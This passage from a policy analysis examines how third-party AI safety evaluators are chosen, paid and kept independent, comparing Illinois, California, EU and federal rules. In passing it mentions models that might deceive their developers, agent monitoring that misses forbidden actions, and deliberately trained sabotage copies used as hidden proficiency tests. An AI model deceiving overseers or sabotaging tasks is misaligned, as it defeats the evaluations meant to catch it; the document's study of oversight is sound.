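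Two contributions at the top of that range would exceed the $71 million that METR raised in its best six months. But if developers paused construction to deal with a serious danger, their capital spending would fall, and the fund would shrink when people most needed it. A reserve or a minimum payment would help prevent this.

The larger problem is that developers could leave. Meta faced this issue when it set up its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about decisions to remove posts. It put $130 million, which was meant to last six years, into a trust and couldn't take the money back. Meta therefore couldn't immediately punish the Board for an unwelcome decision, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A company can put pressure on an outside body without threatening it if everybody knows when the money runs out.

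Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory instead. They compare their plan to the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's reviews of new drugs. Developers would pay an administrator in advance, on a sliding scale, but would have no role in governing it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

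The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work. It would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding extra problems, since a reward for each problem would encourage exaggeration. The administrator would not see any of the findings, so that it stays impartial. A separate oversight body would read the full reports and inspect some evaluations at random.

This plan removes more conflicts than a voluntary fund would, but most of the bodies it relies on don't exist yet, and creating them could take years. It would also give a single administrator a lot of power. If developers or politicians gained influence over that administrator, they could affect every evaluation at once, whereas today they would have to pressure several organisations. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want outside audits of the fund and public oversight of its budget. Two of them work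 for Humane Intelligence, which could benefit from more money for outside evaluation.

### Assignment by a third body

Someone other than the developer can choose the evaluator even if the developer still pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a bank, appoint the reviewer itself and send the bank the bill. Gujarat's current system also takes the choice away from plants while charging them a fixed price. In the example with five evaluators, taking the choice away from the developer would cut its chance of a pass from 97% to 50% without any new source of money.

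But choosing evaluators at random is riskier for AI than it was for audits in Gujarat. Auditors there took standard measurements, and 42 audit firms were at work in the first year. In AI, an expert in biological weapons can't necessarily judge whether a model is deceiving its developer. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators submit detailed plans. The administrator would reject evaluators without the right skills or security and compare prices only among the rest. If several were suitable, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition.

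It seems fair to let developers object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the necessary skills, but someone independent would have to judge each objection. If a developer could reject any of the five evaluators without giving a reason, it could keep objecting until it got the most lenient one.

Rotation also has a drawback, because evaluators need time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments last longer than a year in fields where an auditor must first learn a client's systems. The evaluator would then know more, but would also spend more time among the developer's staff.

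Evaluators assigned by someone else still depend on the developer for access. The developer could give an unwelcome evaluator less time or fewer documents.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some scholars want governments to set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces one version to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and another to Dean Ball. Supporters argue that these organisations would understand AI better than government agencies do, and that competing with each other would push them to keep their methods up to date.

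Several American states have passed or considered laws based on this idea. AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to offer whatever developers wanted, which could be technical skill but could also be an easy pass. Licensing would keep out incompetent verifiers but wouldn't stop a developer from looking for a lenient one among the rest.

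Gujarat's old rules were in effect a licensing system that was fairly strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify those who filed false reports. An audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings, because nobody regularly checked their measurements and plants could choose their own auditors.

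A public register of evaluations would reduce shopping here too, because readers could see any failures that came before a pass. The licensing body would also need its own staff to repeat some of the tests.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay for some of the harm a developer's models caused, so it would want to know how dangerous they were before setting the premium. It could hire an evaluator and pass the cost on to the developer through the premium. Brundage and colleagues also think this arrangement deserves attention, because a falsely reassuring report could cost the insurer a lot of money.

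Developers could still shop around. If five insurers assessed the same company, the cheapest offer might come from the one that most underestimated the danger. But unlike an evaluator known for leniency, that insurer would pay part of the cost of its mistake.

Having insurers choose and pay evaluators works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large, such as a model leaking customers' data or breaking into another company's computers. Insurers would see claims regularly and learn which evaluators had predicted them. For the worst disasters, an insurer's losses would understate the danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an average of $1 billion a year. An insurer that could pay no more than $20 billion before going bankrupt would expect to lose only $20 million a year, or 2% of the average damage. The other 98% would give it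 little financial reason to pay for a thorough investigation.

The insurer would also care only about harm that a court could hold the developer responsible for. Tech Policy Press therefore calls for clearer liability laws, and warns that AI risks may be harder to insure than car accidents because they could affect the whole world at once. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Compulsory insurance would need companies willing to sell it, or a government that agreed to cover the largest losses. If a government covered those losses, taxpayers would bear the risk and the insurer would have little reason to investigate it.

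### Checking the evaluator's work

All of these arrangements need a way to check an evaluator's work. In Gujarat, a college could repeat a measurement at the same chimney a few days later. To repeat an AI evaluation, developers would have to store each tested version of a model and make it available again, which would cost far less than training it.

Paying for accuracy is harder, because nobody knows the correct answer to questions like whether a model would deceive its developer. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with a second team could encourage both to give the conventional answer. But an oversight body could create cases where it knows the answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among evaluators' routine work. The body could, for example, have a developer train a copy of a model to sabotage certain tasks, then send it to an evaluator as an ordinary assignment.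 An evaluator that repeatedly missed the sabotage would get less work, regardless of who paid for it.

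## What laws and standards require of evaluators

Legislators have adopted few of these ideas. Illinois has the only American law that makes AI developers undergo outside audits, and it lets them choose and pay their auditors. California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. A bill in Congress would license auditors, though developers would still hire them. The European Union's rules on outside evaluation are in a voluntary code.

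### Annual audits in Illinois

Starting in January 2028, the Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits of companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. It passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the US that requires outside audits. Neither California nor New York, which has its own safety law, the RAISE Act, requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

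The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having "a financial interest in the other party", and bars fees that depend on the results. The act doesn't define a financial interest. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so it presumably couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor. Accenture's case is harder because it has a joint business group with Anthropic, but could argue that selling Claude to customers doesn't give it a financial interest in Anthropic.

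The act is more lenient with individual auditors. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, but the act doesn't bar people with conflicts from the team. Someone with $2 million of the developer's shares could apparently work on the audit if the report disclosed the holding.

Auditors must receive all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of documents the developer has published under the act. The developer can require auditors to read these at its offices and forbid them to take notes. The act does not mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model, so an auditor might have to argue for both.

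The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. These terms are better than those in many of the contracts that evaluators signed in 2025 and 2026, because the developer can't withhold an unfavourable report. But the developer decides what to redact, and the act doesn't provide for outside review of those decisions. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version.

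The auditor assesses whether the developer has met the act's requirements, above all whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The largest weakness of this audit is that the developer writes the framework and sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. If a framework promised that monitoring software would catch 90% of forbidden actions by AI agents, and the auditor found that it missed 12 of 40, the auditor would have to report a deviation. If the framework promised only "appropriate monitoring", the same result might count as compliance, although the auditor could still criticise it in the report's section on internal controls.

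Developers already use vague wording about outside testing. In their current frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". A developer whose framework uses such wording could probably skip outside testing of a model and still pass its Illinois audit.

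### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, approved two bills on auditors in September 2026. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must be registered. This could include an evaluator that checks whether a developer follows the safety framework California requires it to publish, but probably not one that only measures a model's hacking ability.

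The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the company in the area under audit. A broader clause rules out auditors with financial, business or job ties, other than reasonable pay for the audit, that could reasonably be thought to weaken their independence. This clause would make it much harder for Accenture to audit Anthropic than Illinois's wording does.

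An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the version legislators passed lets them accept a job there as soon as they finish the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of those in the bill.

AB 1405 doesn't give auditors a right of access or require anyone to publish their findings. The report goes to the audited company and must list anything the auditor couldn't assess. If the company keeps the report private, the public won't learn about those gaps.

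The second law, SB 813, creates an official status for expert evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. A state agency must publish criteria for granting this status by 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether applicants are free of "operational or management dependence" on the companies they assess. Evaluators can charge those companies market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The agency will have to decide whether free models and office space create operational dependence. If it decides they do, it could exclude METR, which takes no fees, while approving a consultancy that charges them.

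SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these evaluators. Their main incentive to do so may be legal protection, because a court can consider an audit if someone sues the developer over harm caused by its model. Under an early draft described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. That would have made an easy pass more valuable to developers, so dropping the presumption probably reduced the pressure on evaluators to be lenient. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, whose certification can also support a company's case in court, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

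### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signatories must therefore have outsiders test the model itself, which an auditor in Illinois might never do.

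The Code doesn't require an outside evaluator if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through a risk assessment. It also excuses a developer that searches early and can't find anyone qualified, though the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable in such a small field, but the developer judges who is qualified. Illinois law has no similar exception, so a developer that can't find an auditor violates it.

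### The FRONTIER AI Act

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Developers would hire these evaluators, who would report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers. MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that federal AI legislation remained stalled, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced.

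Twice-yearly assessments would find problems sooner than annual audits. If a safety failure is equally likely to begin on any day, an average of six months will pass before the next annual audit, but three months before a twice-yearly one. Developers may release several models in six months.

The bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have protected evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. It would also have overridden some state laws. Even if Congress left state laws in place, Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own, provided the federal audit rules were at least substantially equivalent.

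### Voluntary promises and standards

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Reuters reports that the accord doesn't explain how evaluations should work. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise after either a week of testing or a year of embedded assessment.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more specific about time and says that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days. SecureBio had four with Astra. But AEF-1 is adopted by evaluators, so it can change a developer's behaviour only if enough of them refuse work on worse terms. Evaluators that fear losing access may find this difficult.

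In the open letter from September 2026, more than 200 researchers asked for embedded evaluators to have broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and no pay tied to results. The American laws largely leave out retaliation against evaluators, and the Illinois rule on other business is less strict than the one in the letter.

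The letter and the Forum are probably connected. Charnock and colleagues attribute a set of minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments to the Forum, and Reuters describes the letter as the evaluators' own "minimum conditions". It is unclear from either account whether the Forum wrote the letter or only supports similar terms.

| Text | Who selects | Who pays | Ties barred | Access owed | What must be published |
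|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer | Not specified | Evaluators must be independent and external | Adequate access, information and time | A summary of the developer's own report, where needed to manage the risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, with no link to results | A financial interest in either direction | All materials reasonably necessary | The auditor's report, with the developer's redactions |
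| California AB 1405 | Not specified | The audited company may pay | Interests that impair independence, recent jobs and auditing one's own work | None guaranteed | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an evaluator | Developer may pay market rates | Operational or management dependence, as a factor in approval | None guaranteed | No individual findings |
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
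| Open letter | No demand reported | Pay can't depend on findings | Other significant business | Broad access inside the developer | Whatever the evaluator decides |

### What "independent" is left to mean

Under the American laws, an auditor can count as independent even if the developer chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year. These laws mainly rule out shared ownership and bonuses for favorable results. They don't address an auditor's hope of repeat business, which was the main problem with pollution audits in Gujarat.

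A developer in Illinois could also shop for an auditor. It could pay three firms for informal reviews in 2027, then hire the most lenient for the official audit in 2028. The act requires the developer to publish the official report, but doesn't mention earlier reviews. Illinois could have prevented this by assigning auditors itself. It already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so it could collect audit fees in the same way.

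The laws also don't specify how thorough an audit must be. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few exist for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. If Illinois required each report to state its level, readers could tell a quick document review from a thorough investigation.

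### Who enforces the rules

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the Illinois law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more. They may worry more about a bad audit report than about the penalty, since customers and investors can read the report.

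The act sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly reports that a developer complied. The lead auditor must sign the report, which puts their reputation at risk, but the act doesn't create a body to license auditors or repeat their work. Like California's SB 53, the act protects employees who report dangers to the authorities but doesn't list auditors among the people they can report to.

California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to its attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The state can investigate when someone reports misconduct, but AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine checks, so enforcement depends on people noticing bad audits and reporting them. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to notice, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report misconduct.

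### Industry's objections and the replies

Software companies have argued that these laws come too early and will add to their costs. BSA (2025), their trade association, opposed AB 1405. It later called a California-only system for approving evaluators premature, even after legislators removed a planned safety commission and minimum standards from SB 813. An analysis for the California Legislature quotes a warning that coordinating responsibilities under AB 1405 could make it more expensive to implement.

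Duplicate audits would waste scarce expertise, and the laws partly address this. SB 813 requires the agency to accept audits for similar requirements where practicable. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a single point of contact at each developer to save time. Given their revenue, the companies that Illinois covers also have a weak case for objecting to the cost of an annual audit.

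Developers' concerns about security are more serious, because an auditor could leak trade secrets or details that help hackers. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their own premises, and Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical security than remote access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check evaluators' security before they start, and that evaluators who mishandle secrets lose their status. They would also let an arbitrator settle disputes about access, so that developers couldn't use security as an excuse to refuse it.

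The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest objection to answer. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who often share social networks and ways of thinking with developers' staff. They recommend training, certification and a wider range of skills. Illinois accepts auditors that contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm could supply the audit experience and hire specialists.

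The number of evaluators needed for audits may be manageable. Apollo assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. If auditing each of six developers took as much effort, annual audits would need 12 full-time evaluators and twice-yearly audits would need 24, about half the size of METR's staff. Illinois passed its law about a year and a half before the first audits are due, which leaves some time to train evaluators.
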